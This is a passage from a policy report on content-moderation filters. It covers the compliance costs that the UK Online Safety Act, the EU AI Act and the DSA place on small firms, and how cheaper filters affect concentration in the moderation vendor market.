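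The Act also gives platforms a reason to remove too much. A platform that takes down a lawful picture in good faith, because the facts make its publication look unlawful, is protected from legal claims over the removal. If it keeps an unlawful picture, it risks a large penalty. A small forum that can't investigate whether someone consented will be tempted to remove whatever people complain about, and the Act does not set up an appeal for people whose posts are removed.

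### What a small firm pays besides the software

Ofcom estimates that building a hash-matching system costs at least £17,000. That is about twice the £8,500 a year that the impact assessment estimates a high-risk micro firm would spend on all its duties, though the £8,500 is in older prices. A text filter that applies a written rule takes less engineering, but the firm must still connect and test it.

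Ofcom's enforcement against file-sharing sites is the best evidence that smaller services can comply. SCL's *Ofcom issues update on Online Safety Act investigations* (2025) reports that Ofcom had serious concerns about two of them, 1Fichier and Gofile. Both then installed perceptual hash matching to find child abuse images, and Ofcom took no further action. Four others that Ofcom had investigated (Krakenfiles, Nippydrive, Nippyshare and Nippyspace) blocked visitors from the UK instead.

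Two of these six services adopted the technology and four left the UK market. The four may have found the technology too expensive, objected to British regulation, or had too few British users to justify the effort. Blocking the UK also removes the risk of a fine, which cheaper software does not. Users elsewhere can still reach any illegal files on those sites as easily as before.

The two successes are stronger evidence for hash matching than for custom filters, which usually create much more review work.

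Even a poor filter may create little reviewing work for a very small forum. Suppose a village forum receives 2,000 posts a month, one of which breaks its rule. With a false alarm rate of 2%, the filter would flag about 40 innocent posts, which a volunteer could check in 40 minutes. The main burden is the time needed to set up and test the filter, which doesn't shrink in proportion to the number of posts.

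### Whether the filter suits what people post

Bradley's brief shows where terrorist material circulates online. It lists the 20 services that core Islamic State and al-Qaeda channels linked to most often between April 2024 and April 2025. The table, which uses data from the company Human Digital, groups the 37,257 links by type of service.

| Kind of service | Links | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sites apparently run by terrorist groups or their supporters | 21,585 | 58% |
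| Telegram and its publishing tool Telegra.ph | 6,080 | 16% |
| Other messaging services: Threema, Matrix and TeleGuard | 4,321 | 12% |
| File-sharing and text-sharing sites: MediaFire, Files.fm, JustPaste.it, Gofile and Fileditch | 3,482 | 9% |
| Web archives and the site Chirpwire | 1,789 | 5% |

Bradley counts five of the 20 services as probably terrorist-run, but the list describes seven that way, so this report uses seven. The data include duplicates and measure how often the channels linked to a service, not how many people followed the links.

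More than half of the links led to sites whose operators want the material there. A filter won't help, however cheap it is, because these operators would never switch it on. Bradley notes that authorities have to approach the companies that register or support the sites' web addresses. Operators of end-to-end encrypted messaging services can't read what users send, so they can't filter messages on their own servers.

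That leaves the file-sharing and text-sharing sites, which received about a tenth of the links, as the clearest cases where a filter could help a willing small operator. A language model given a written rule could assess a text on JustPaste.it, but hash matching is better suited to a video on MediaFire.

After the racist attack in Buffalo, New York, in May 2022, Twitch removed the gunman's livestream, but a copy on the video site Streamable received more than 3 million views. Facebook users shared the link more than 47,000 times. Streamable later joined the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, whose members share hashes of such videos. A custom text filter could have checked only the copy's title or file name, but a shared hash could have blocked the copy once another member identified the original.

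Some small communities also see only part of what they would need to check. Mastodon, for example, is a network of independently run servers that exchange posts. According to Bradley, administrators can access only their own server's records and often review posts by hand.

### Who runs the filter and checks it

Firms with fewer than ten staff rarely employ anyone to handle compliance. The impact assessment assumes that chief executives of small firms will read the regulations themselves. Small firms told the government they wanted checklists. Many may not know what the law requires. Bradley cites an EU-funded study from October 2024 that found a lack of awareness of the terrorist content rules among small and micro hosts.

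Testing the filter is harder still. The village forum gets one rule-breaking post a month, so collecting 100 of them to test the filter's recall would take more than eight years. The forum could use examples from elsewhere, but then the test would not measure how well the filter works on its own members' posts.

Some services also have many users but little revenue and few employees. The Christchurch Call Foundation, which works against terrorist content online, has therefore defined "smaller" services as those that lack the awareness or capacity to respond to harmful content. A legal test based on capacity would fit the practical problem better than a limit on headcount, but it would be harder to apply, because a firm could keep its duties light by choosing not to hire.

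Small firms can instead act on what a specialist finds. The charity Tech Against Terrorism searches for terrorist content and alerts the services that host it. In the year to December 2022 it sent 10,174 alerts to 57 companies, an average of 178 each, or three or four a week. It reported that 82% of the content came down after an alert. Handling these alerts is far less work than checking the 4,880 posts a month that the forum's own filter would flag in the earlier example, and the specialist does most of the testing. The alerts cover only terrorist material, so a forum with a bullying problem would still need its own moderation.

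### What users gain and lose

If the volunteer at the village forum skips the 40 minutes of checking and lets the filter delete posts, it will remove about 40 innocent posts a month and at most one bad one, which members would probably have reported anyway. Automatic deletion is much easier to justify on a file-sharing site that offenders use to exchange child abuse images, because there is more illegal material to find and each image causes much greater harm.

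Users can also lose a whole community if its operator decides complying with the law is too much trouble. In April 2025 three platforms, BitChute, Gab and Kiwi Farms, announced they were withdrawing from the UK because of the Online Safety Act. Researchers have documented harmful content on all three. Bradley adds that several smaller forums and communities with no such record have closed or blocked UK users, including some on Mastodon that cited the Act's obligations.

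These closures hurt users, but they are poor evidence that filters were too expensive. Ofcom's recommendations on filters don't cover low-risk hobby forums. Their operators still face a risk assessment, the other general duties and a possible fine, and free software removes none of these. Operators may also have had other reasons for closing.

Improving moderation doesn't guarantee that a platform will stay in a country. In 2023, after Ofcom had intervened following the Buffalo attack, BitChute tripled its moderation team and let people without an account report harmful videos, but it left the UK 18 months later.

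The four conditions are most likely to be met at a willing file-sharing business with a serious abuse problem for which hash databases already exist, and least likely at a small discussion forum with few bad posts and one volunteer. Ofcom's codes separate these two cases by risk, so cheaper text filters give little reason to change the forum's duties.

### What the AI Act requires of small deployers

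A small firm that runs an AI system built by someone else has lighter duties than the company that supplies it. The European Union's amending regulation of July 2026 postponed some of these duties and softened others. The table gives the main current rules.

| Rule | Supplier (provider) | Firm using the system (deployer) | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI literacy | Take measures to support staff's understanding of AI | The same | February 2025, softened in July 2026 |
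| Ban on sexual images without consent and child abuse material | Don't market a system meant to make them, or one that foreseeably does so without adequate safeguards | Don't use a system for the purpose of making them | 2 December 2026 |
| Transparency | Ensure that people know they are dealing with AI; mark generated content so that software can detect it | Disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest | 2 August 2026; marking by systems already on the market, 2 December 2026 |
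| Listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, education and credit | Manage risks, document and test the system, have its conformity assessed | Follow the instructions, assign a competent person to oversee it, monitor it and keep its logs | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts | Broadly the same | Broadly the same | 2 August 2028 |

None of these rules requires an ordinary small deployer to add a content filter. A hotel with a customer-service chatbot must take some steps to help its staff understand the tool, but under the amended text the hotel does not have to guarantee any individual's level of knowledge.

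Most of the relief for small firms helps those that build AI. Small suppliers of high-risk systems may use a simplified form for their technical documents, which the bodies that assess those systems must accept. These suppliers may also adapt their quality management to the size of their company. The amendments extend such relief to "small mid-caps", companies too large to count as small or medium-sized but with fewer than 750 staff and a turnover of up to €150 million. The relief doesn't help a deployer that only uses a finished product, because it doesn't have to write these documents.

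The relief also doesn't reduce the main expense. *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), an article by ACT, a trade association for small developers, cites Commission assessments that compliance for a single high-risk product costs hundreds of thousands of euros. ACT has an interest in stressing the burden, but it is right that a later deadline doesn't make the work cheaper.

Cheap filters matter more for small suppliers of image generators. The ban on sexual images has no exemption for small firms. A two-person company that puts its own name on an app built on an open image generator is a provider, so it needs safeguards that are reasonable for that system and in line with the state of the art. If a cheap filter reliably blocked requests to undress people, the company would find it hard to justify leaving it out. The argument from cheap filters largely holds here, because the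 law already requires safeguards and a better filter raises the standard they must meet.

### When changing a filter changes a firm's legal role

A hotel that adds a filter to block rude replies from its chatbot remains a deployer of the chatbot. If it builds the filter itself from an open model, it is arguably the filter's provider, since the Act's definition includes systems a firm develops for its own use. This makes little practical difference, because ordinary content moderation is not on the list of high-risk uses.

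A firm's legal role changes if it gives an AI system a new purpose that is on the high-risk list. Suppose a small private college uses a language model to keep advertising off its student forum, and a tutor rewrites the prompt so that the model looks for cheating during online tests. Detecting prohibited behaviour by students in tests is a listed high-risk use. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, the college would become the provider of a high-risk system, with the supplier's duties, once those rules apply in December 2027. With policy-as-prompt, changing a system's purpose only requires editing the prompt, but the legal duties that follow could cost far more than the software.

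The 2026 amendments give a firm in this position some help by requiring the original supplier to provide technical documents, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and allow access for testing. But a supplier can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. Suppliers that don't want the extra work have an obvious reason to include this restriction in their terms.

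Free components can leave a small firm with even less support. A third party that supplies part of a high-risk system must normally agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and help it will give. Those who publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, except for general-purpose AI models. A college that built its cheating detector around a free, specialised classifier might therefore save a licence fee but have to produce much of the evidence about the classifier on its own.

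Removing a safety filter can carry more legal risk than adding one. A design studio that disables the filter on an image generator for its own lawful work does not break the new ban. But if the studio sells access to the unfiltered version under its own brand, it becomes a provider, and the missing filter may make the product illegal.

### The UK's power to cover AI services

Many chatbots that only answer one customer at a time fall outside the Online Safety Act, because their users don't encounter each other's content. Smith reports that Parliament has already added powers to bring AI services into scope in their own right for AI-generated illegal content. Ministers can do so through secondary legislation, without a new Act.

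The burden on small firms would depend largely on who has to comply. The Online Safety Act generally places its duties on whoever controls access to a service. If ministers kept that approach, a hotel that offers a chatbot on its website could become responsible for illegal content the chatbot generates, even though another company built the model and its safeguards. The EU's AI Act leaves most of that responsibility with the supplier.

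A cheap filter would then be more useful to the hotel than it is now, because the hotel could place one between the model and its guests. But the hotel would still have to show that the filter worked, and it would know less about the model than the company that trained it. Ministers could avoid much of this duplicated testing by placing the duty on suppliers, who could test a filter once for all their customers.

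## Whether cheaper filters spread or concentrate the vendor market

Cheaper filters may not open the vendor market to newcomers, even if they remove the need for labelled data for each customer. A service that has to comply with the DSA or the Online Safety Act also buys things that a language model can't supply, and the firms that sell those things may keep their customers however cheap filters get.

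### What a compliance customer buys

| What the service buys | Does a cheap model replace it? | What the service still pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions on posts under its own rules | Mostly, for text | Writing and testing the rule |
| Human review | Partly | People to check doubtful posts |
| Records and reports for regulators | Partly, by drafting explanations | Software that logs every decision; measuring error rates |
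| Appeals handling | Hardly | Qualified staff and a way to track each case |
| Independent audits | No | The auditor |
| Hash lists | No | Membership of a hash-sharing body, or a vendor with access |
| Age checks | No | A provider that verifies or estimates users' ages |

A dating app with 200 staff might replace its vendor's classifier with a small model that applies the app's own written rule. The app would still have to record each decision, tell users why it removed their posts, pass complaints to qualified staff and report its filter's error rates every year. If the same vendor's software does all this, the app remains a customer for everything except classification, the part that became cheap.

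Many vendors that emerged after about 2018 have built their businesses this way. Shulruff and colleagues explain that these vendors often still make classifiers, but sell them inside software suites they call "marketplaces" or "operating systems". A customer's whole moderation process then depends on the suite, so changing vendors is expensive and may break something. Such a vendor can even benefit from cheap models by putting one in its suite and keeping the saving.

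Cheap models have removed one barrier to entry, the cost of labelled data, which held back start-ups in the mid-2010s. But firms that can enter the market easily may still find it hard to make a profit. Bernard (2024) warned in *Trust & Safety for Investors* that moderation products could become less distinctive as well as cheaper, so that a new start-up would struggle to explain why anyone should choose it.

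Bernard also saw a danger that governments would license favoured vendors and shut out the rest. The UK's accreditation scheme for tools that search private messages could have this effect on a small scale. A newcomer with a good, cheap model would still have to pass the government's accuracy standards before Ofcom could order anyone to use its product.

### How to measure concentration

The usual measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of all the firms' percentage shares:

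**HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²**

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by summing the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, cite 2010 US guidelines that treat a market above 2,500 as highly concentrated. A merger that adds 100 points or more can attract regulators' attention.

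Suppose five vendors hold 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the market for filters. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared market shares, is 1,600 + 900 + 225 + 100 + 25 = 2,850. If cheap models let newcomers in until ten vendors hold 10% each, the index falls to 10 × 100 = 1,000, which means the market has become much less concentrated.

But suppose seven of the ten vendors run their filters on one company's language model and the other three on another's. The underlying models then have shares of 70% and 30%, and the index is 4,900 + 900 = 5,800. Customers can choose among ten vendors, but a price rise by the first model maker would affect seven of them.

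How much this matters depends on how the vendors get the model. If they rent it over the internet, its maker can change the price, alter the model or withdraw it. If they download the weights under an open licence, as anyone can with gpt-oss-safeguard, each vendor can keep running its own copy, and the maker has much less power over them. Even then, the seven filters might make many of the same mistakes, so if one service wrongly removes a user's post, another might remove it too.

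Mergers can concentrate the market again. When two vendors merge, the index rises by twice the product of their shares. In the five-vendor market, merging the two smallest would add 2 × 10 × 5 = 100 points, and merging the two largest would add 2,400.

### What the vendor surveys count

Reliable market shares don't seem to exist for any part of the trust-and-safety industry, so its actual concentration index is unknown. Most specialist vendors are private companies that don't publish their sales. The evidence is mainly surveys, company counts and announced deals.

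The most useful count is from a March 2024 market report by the consultancy Duco, which Bernard describes. Duco identified 222 companies that sold trust-and-safety services to platforms. About 62 of them seemed to be software firms for which this was the main business. If those 62 had equal shares, the index for that group would be about 161. If one of them had 70% of sales, it would be above 4,900. The number of firms alone is therefore a poor measure of concentration. Without a comparable later count, it is also impossible to tell whether that number has grown since custom filters became cheap.

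It also matters who paid for the research. The British government, which was promoting the country's "safety tech" industry, commissioned annual studies of the sector. Paladin Capital Group, which invests in the field, then hired the same consultants for similar reports on the American and international industries. A philanthropic fund whose backers include Google and Discord paid for Duco's report, which makes the case for investing in vendors. Bernard points out that the report covers the risks only briefly.

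Commercial forecasts deserve more suspicion. Conectys, an outsourcing company that sells content moderation, repeats an estimate by Mordor Intelligence that the market was worth $11.63 billion in 2025 and will reach $23.20 billion by 2030. Such exact figures are implausible for an industry of mostly private firms. The total also depends on whether it includes moderation that platforms do themselves. Duco's experts disagreed about how much of the growth in software spending would go to vendors rather than in-house teams. Even a correct total would not show how many firms shared the market.

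### Outsourcers, software suites and detection firms

*The Evolving Trust and Safety Vendor Ecosystem* (Bernard, 2023) divides the industry into outsourcing companies, firms that sell complete moderation software, and firms that sell single tools. Cheap models affect each group differently.

One person at the industry's 2023 conference said that outsourcers employed about 100,000 front-line moderators. An executive at the outsourcer TaskUs told Bernard that its moderation revenue had been flat for a few years, while labelling data for machine learning made up a growing share of its work. Policy-as-prompt threatens both sources of income because services that use it need fewer people to make routine decisions and far fewer labels to build a filter.

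The consultancy PwC predicts in its *Trust and Safety Outlook 2026* (2026) that the volume of front-line moderation will level off and eventually fall, even as platforms grow. Platforms would then rely less on large outsourcers and more on specialists, such as pharmacologists who assess medical answers, teams that attack AI systems to find weaknesses, and analysts who document automated decisions for regulators. If PwC is right, work would spread to more kinds of supplier, though there might be only a few suppliers of each kind.

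PwC sells advice in this field and benefits if clients believe their current arrangements are out of date. Its survey covered 2,000 American adults, who can say what they want from platforms but not which suppliers platforms are hiring, so the predictions about suppliers are PwC's own judgement.

PwC also warns that AI isn't automatically cheaper than human reviewers. Its examples are Microsoft, which reversed course on staff access to AI tools because of the cost, and Uber, which spent its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months. Neither example involves moderation. In the earlier forum example, a small model checked posts for $20 a month, while human review would have cost $40,000. The warning makes more sense for systems in which several models reason at length about each case.

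Before custom filters became cheap, ActiveFence already planned to consolidate the market for complete moderation software, partly by buying smaller services. Its chief executive, Noam Schwartz, told Bernard about the plan in 2023, when the company had just raised $100 million. Bernard warned that a few vendors could end up controlling access to trust-and-safety resources.

The table lists six deals since then or shortly before.

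| Date | Buyer | What it bought | What the seller did |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | ActiveFence | Rewire | Made models that detect harmful text |
| By July 2023 | Kroll, an investigations consultancy | Crisp | Gathered intelligence on online threats |
| September 2023 | ActiveFence | Spectrum Labs | Sold text classifiers and moderation software |
| January 2025 | IntouchCX, a customer-service outsourcer | WebPurify | Combined AI filters with human moderators |
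| By July 2025 | ROOST | Technology from Cove | Sold moderation software |
| November 2026 | TrollWall AI | Elv.ai | Moderated comments on social media |

The purchases by ActiveFence (now called Alice) fit Schwartz's plan. ActiveFence (2023) said that Rewire's text models would join its moderation platform, and Alice's *ActiveFence Continues Expansion with Spectrum Labs Acquisition* (2023) presents the Spectrum Labs deal as another addition to an integrated product. Small open models such as CoPE appeared later, so they can't explain these deals. According to Mergr's *IntouchCX Acquires WebPurify*, the outsourcer IntouchCX bought WebPurify on 7 January 2025. The purchase gave IntouchCX its own automated moderation.

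The most recent deal looks more like what one would expect in a market where filters are easy to make. TrollWall AI and Elv.ai were both Slovak companies founded in 2022. Vranová (2026) reports in *TrollWall AI Buys Rival Elv.ai to Dominate Europe's Comment Moderation Market* that they competed for the same clients for years and fought price wars. TrollWall then bought its rival for an undisclosed sum and moved Elv.ai's clients, mostly media outlets and public institutions, to its own software.

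Price competition may have made it hard for both firms to earn enough. But their small home market and shared investor, CB ESPRI Impact One, could have favoured a merger anyway. Their rivalry had also benefited customers by pushing both companies to improve their products for languages that large technology firms often neglect. Those customers now have one fewer specialist to choose from.

A list of acquisitions leaves out new firms, so it makes any industry look as if it is shrinking. Zentropi, with its CoPE models, is one new entrant. Established companies can also move into the field. The Datatech Times' *Kroll launches online safety and AI compliance service globally* (2026) reported on 4 December that Kroll would help platforms and AI providers comply with the Online Safety Act, the DSA and the AI Act. Kroll is a new competitor in compliance advice, but it entered with an established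 name and a vendor it had already bought.

### Free tools from ROOST

A vendor that has lost its advantage in filters can still earn money from the software around them. But ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), the non-profit that hosts the free policy packs mentioned earlier, is now giving away much of that software too.

ROOST has two main products. Osprey, which Discord built and donated, applies rules to large streams of activity and helps staff investigate coordinated abuse. Coop is a system for reviewing posts, handling appeals and recording decisions. ROOST acquired the technology behind Coop from Cove, a start-up in Bernard's 2023 survey that had sold it commercially. Cove's former competitors now have to compete with a free product based on that technology.

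*Coop 1.0* describes the first version of Coop that ROOST considers ready for everyday use. The software works with established child-safety detection tools and sends reports of child abuse images directly to NCMEC. An operator can require moderators to choose a policy reason before they act, which creates some of the records a regulator may ask for.

One company that serves tens of millions of users told ROOST that running Coop in-house had cut its yearly spending on safety tools by about 95%. ROOST doesn't name the company, and the overall saving would be smaller if that estimate leaves out extra staff needed to run Coop. For example, if spending on tools fell from $400,000 to $20,000 a year but the company needed an extra engineer at $150,000, its total cost would be $170,000, a saving of about 58%.

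Staff costs matter because ROOST doesn't run the software for anyone, as its *Trust & Safety Across the Fediverse* (2026) explains. Each service has to install it, keep it secure and repair it, or pay somebody else to. Vendors could therefore host free software for a fee. They would have less power over customers than the owner of a closed suite, since a dissatisfied customer could run the same software elsewhere.

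Free and paid tools also coexist. The social network Bluesky uses Coop, a free tool, according to Off Protocol's *Policy Without Tools Is Just Poetry*. Bluesky is also on the client list of Tremau, a French company that sells moderation software. It may have switched from one to the other or may use them for different tasks. Either way, a vendor's client list is poor evidence of its market share.

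ROOST depends on some of the companies whose dominance it might reduce. Its founding partners include OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox, as well as Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and several foundations, according to a copy of ROOST's project page. By helping, the large companies can share the cost of tools they all need. Google and OpenAI also sell language models that customers may connect to the free software, so a more open market for review tools could bring more business to a concentrated market for models.

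If the funders left, services could legally keep using and modifying the code, but they would still need someone to fix security faults and adapt it when NCMEC changed how it accepts reports. A large platform could assign an engineer to this, but a volunteer forum would depend on others.

### The closure of Perspective API

Perspective API, a free filter launched in 2017 by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, shows what can happen when users depend on a service they can't copy. It scores comments for "toxicity", roughly meaning rudeness likely to drive people out of a discussion. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filter handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Publishers including the New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems.

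The service will end on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and Jigsaw is offering no direct help with switching to another tool. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and "less demand for a standalone tool specific to this area". By this account, the availability of capable general models contributed to a supplier leaving the market. Users have more alternatives than they had in 2017, but they have lost a free one with a ready-made definition of what to look for.

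Some of them may move to another Google product. Participants on the support site of Discourse, which makes forum software, discussed replacing the Perspective plugin with general language models. One forum owner had found an older version of Google's Gemini Flash inadequate, and another participant recommended the current version. A forum that followed this advice would still depend on Google, but would now use a model with published prices.

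A forum that replaces Perspective has to choose a new score threshold and test it on its own posts. It may have hidden every comment that Perspective scored above 0.8, but a score of 0.8 means something different in another filter. Jigsaw calibrated Perspective's scores on a set in which half the comments were toxic, a far higher share than an ordinary forum receives.

Dependence on Perspective had caused problems well before the closure. Jigsaw retrained the model without letting users stay on an older version. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that rescored a widely used set of test prompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed the other way, which reduced the number of toxic prompts by 49%. A forum that automatically hid comments above a fixed score could have started hiding different comments without changing its settings. Perspective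 also processed only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit missing from its documentation.

Open weights prevent this kind of surprise. When ROOST and OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* described it as a shared resource that nobody could withdraw. A downloaded copy also stays the same until its operator changes it. But OpenAI has no obligation to improve the model, so it may fall behind as language and abuse change. Operators can fix some of that by editing the written rule, for instance to explain a new insult.

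### What happened to web vendors after the GDPR

The closest measured case of regulation changing a vendor market is the GDPR, a privacy law that took effect on 25 May 2018 and made it riskier for websites to share visitors' personal data with outside companies. Johnson and colleagues studied how this affected the vendors that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics, hosting and similar services.

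The study started with the 2,000 most popular websites in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world, which gave 27,303 usable sites after removing duplicates and failures. Software visited each site's home page as if from France and recorded which vendors the page contacted. It did this once in the two days before the deadline and 13 more times by early December. A vendor's market share was its share of all the links between websites and vendors.

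| Measure | Just before the GDPR | One week after | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of vendors per site | 14.5 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| HHI, all vendors | 146 | 171 | 146 |
| HHI, advertising | 348 | 436 | 367 |
| HHI, privacy compliance | 3,925 | 4,116 | 5,985 |

Websites cut about 15% of their vendors within a week, and concentration rose by 17% because the sites mostly kept the largest vendors. When a site had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor and dropped one of them, it kept Google 98.9% of the time. Without Google and Facebook, the concentration index would have fallen from 46 to 43. Both companies lost customers, but smaller vendors lost proportionately more.

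The overall effect had disappeared by the end of the year. Advertising, the category regulators watched most closely, remained about 6% more concentrated than before the deadline.

Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may have preferred large vendors because those vendors offered better products or better compliance, which reduced legal risk. A platform choosing moderation software under the DSA could reason the same way. Its lawyer may find a well-known supplier easier to defend to a regulator than a cheaper start-up with a slightly better filter.

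The privacy-compliance category is closest to trust and safety, because the law increased demand for it. The number of these vendors per site had more than doubled by December, from a low base of about two per hundred sites. Over the same period, the index rose from 3,825 to 5,985, and the top two vendors' combined share grew from 83% to 92%. (The index's starting value differs from the one in the table because the software reached a slightly different set of sites in December.) On these figures, regulation both enlarged and concentrated the market.

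That result is weaker than it looks because the list of vendors behind the index left out newcomers to the privacy market. Johnson and colleagues found 17 more privacy-related vendor domains by hand, and including them might have lowered the index considerably. The previous leader, TrustArc, also did badly. In the few cases where a site had used both TrustArc and a competitor and later dropped one, it always dropped TrustArc. A compliance market may therefore concentrate around a new firm rather than the old leader.

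The study also has limits as evidence about the GDPR itself. The law affected nearly every website with European visitors, so the researchers had no clean comparison group, and they had only one scan from before the deadline. Regulators imposed few fines in 2018, which may help explain why the effect faded. The researchers counted links, not sales, so they couldn't tell whether the largest vendors raised their prices.

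The results are also hard to apply to safety filters because the GDPR gave websites a reason to use fewer vendors, while the online safety laws give services reasons to buy more tools and advice. The preference for well-known names may carry over, but the 17% increase can't serve as a forecast.

### Whether the DSA created an industry that wants more rules

Critics of the DSA argue that it has created companies with a financial interest in more regulation of speech. *Censorship Industry*, by the campaign group Foundation for Freedom Online, makes this case against Tremau. Louis-Victor de Franssu, the company's chief executive, previously worked on online content regulation as deputy to France's ambassador for digital affairs. He co-founded Tremau in 2021, while the EU was negotiating the DSA. Tremau's software, Nima, handles complaints, notices, risk assessments and reports, all tasks the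 DSA requires of at least some platforms.

The group says large consultancies and law firms now also sell DSA services. It describes a cycle in which officials help write rules, then leave to sell companies ways to comply with them.

Vendors do have a financial interest in stricter regulation, and people who work in the field accept this. Shulruff and colleagues, one of whom works at Meta, write that vendors stand to gain from stricter rules on content and liability, because platforms that must do more to comply will buy more from them. Bernard reports a similar suspicion in the UK, where sceptics have suggested that parts of the Online Safety Act were meant to bring business to British safety companies.

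Vendors' interest in more rules doesn't prove that they brought those rules about. The Foundation itself says that de Franssu's career does not imply wrongdoing, and that no public evidence shows exactly how Tremau's American clients use its tools. Tremau raised €3 million in 2025, far less than the $100 million ActiveFence raised in 2023. Tremau claims to moderate more than a billion items a month, but the figure is hard to interpret because the company doesn't explain what counts as an item.

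The DSA has also been less profitable for software vendors than the charge suggests. Founders of these companies told Wright, one of Shulruff's co-authors, that the law had brought fewer new customers than many people expected. They said this in 2025 or earlier, before the Commission had issued any substantial fines, so demand may have grown since. Defenders of the law can also reply that most regulation creates compliance work. Keller, whom Shulruff and colleagues quote, compares the DSA's procedures to the rules for bank transactions and factory safety inspections.

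Cheap filters could strengthen vendors' interest in regulation. A firm that sold spam detection could find customers whatever the law required, because spam drives users away. If a $20 model now does that job, more of the firm's income has to come from reports, complaint systems and audits, which many customers buy only because a law requires them. Lawmakers who consult vendors about new duties should ask which of the vendors' products would sell without those duties.

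### Build or buy for the 200,000-post forum

The forum in the earlier examples checks 200,000 posts a month. It has to choose between connecting a language model to its existing software, installing Coop, and subscribing to a commercial suite. The table uses the earlier figures of $20 for the model and $480 for 24 hours of review. The hours of technical upkeep, at $50 an hour, and the server price are assumptions.

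| Monthly cost | Model connected to the forum's software | Coop with the same model | Commercial suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | $20 | $20 | Included |
| Server | $0 | $50 | Included |
| Technical upkeep | $100 (2 hours) | $300 (6 hours) | $50 (1 hour) |
| Review | $480 | $480 | $480 |
| Total | $600 | $850 | $530 plus the subscription |

On these assumptions, the suite is the cheapest option only if it costs less than $70 a month. If its screens cut moderators' review time by a quarter, it saves another $120, and the forum could pay up to $190. A better filter could be worth more than that, since halving the number of flagged posts without missing more bad ones would save $240 in review. The forum should ask for a trial on its own posts before paying for a better filter.

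A forum with few technical problems and a usable review queue can therefore do without a vendor. A forum on Discourse, for example, could use the software's own AI and automation features. Coop becomes more attractive if the forum accepts pictures and needs hash matching and reports to NCMEC, since these would take much longer to build. The forum would still have to arrange access to a hash list.

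Help with legal paperwork can be worth more than the filter itself. In the example, 1,600 of the 2,400 posts flagged each month break the rule. If the forum has users in the EU, it must tell most of the people who wrote those posts why it removed them, even if a small firm runs the forum. Writing these explanations at two minutes each would take a moderator 53 hours a month and cost about $1,070. A template for each rule would reduce this to almost nothing, so the forum should check that its software can fill one in and save a copy.

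If the firm behind the forum outgrows the DSA's small-firm exemption, it will need a complaints system and yearly reports with error rates. A suite that provides both could then be worth a subscription of several hundred dollars. The forum could instead add Coop and write the report itself.

Whichever option it chooses, the forum should keep its written rule, labelled test posts and record of past decisions in files it controls, so that it can try another model in about a day. A contract with a vendor should let the forum export all three and require the vendor to give notice before changing the model, so that the forum can repeat its tests before the new version starts removing posts.
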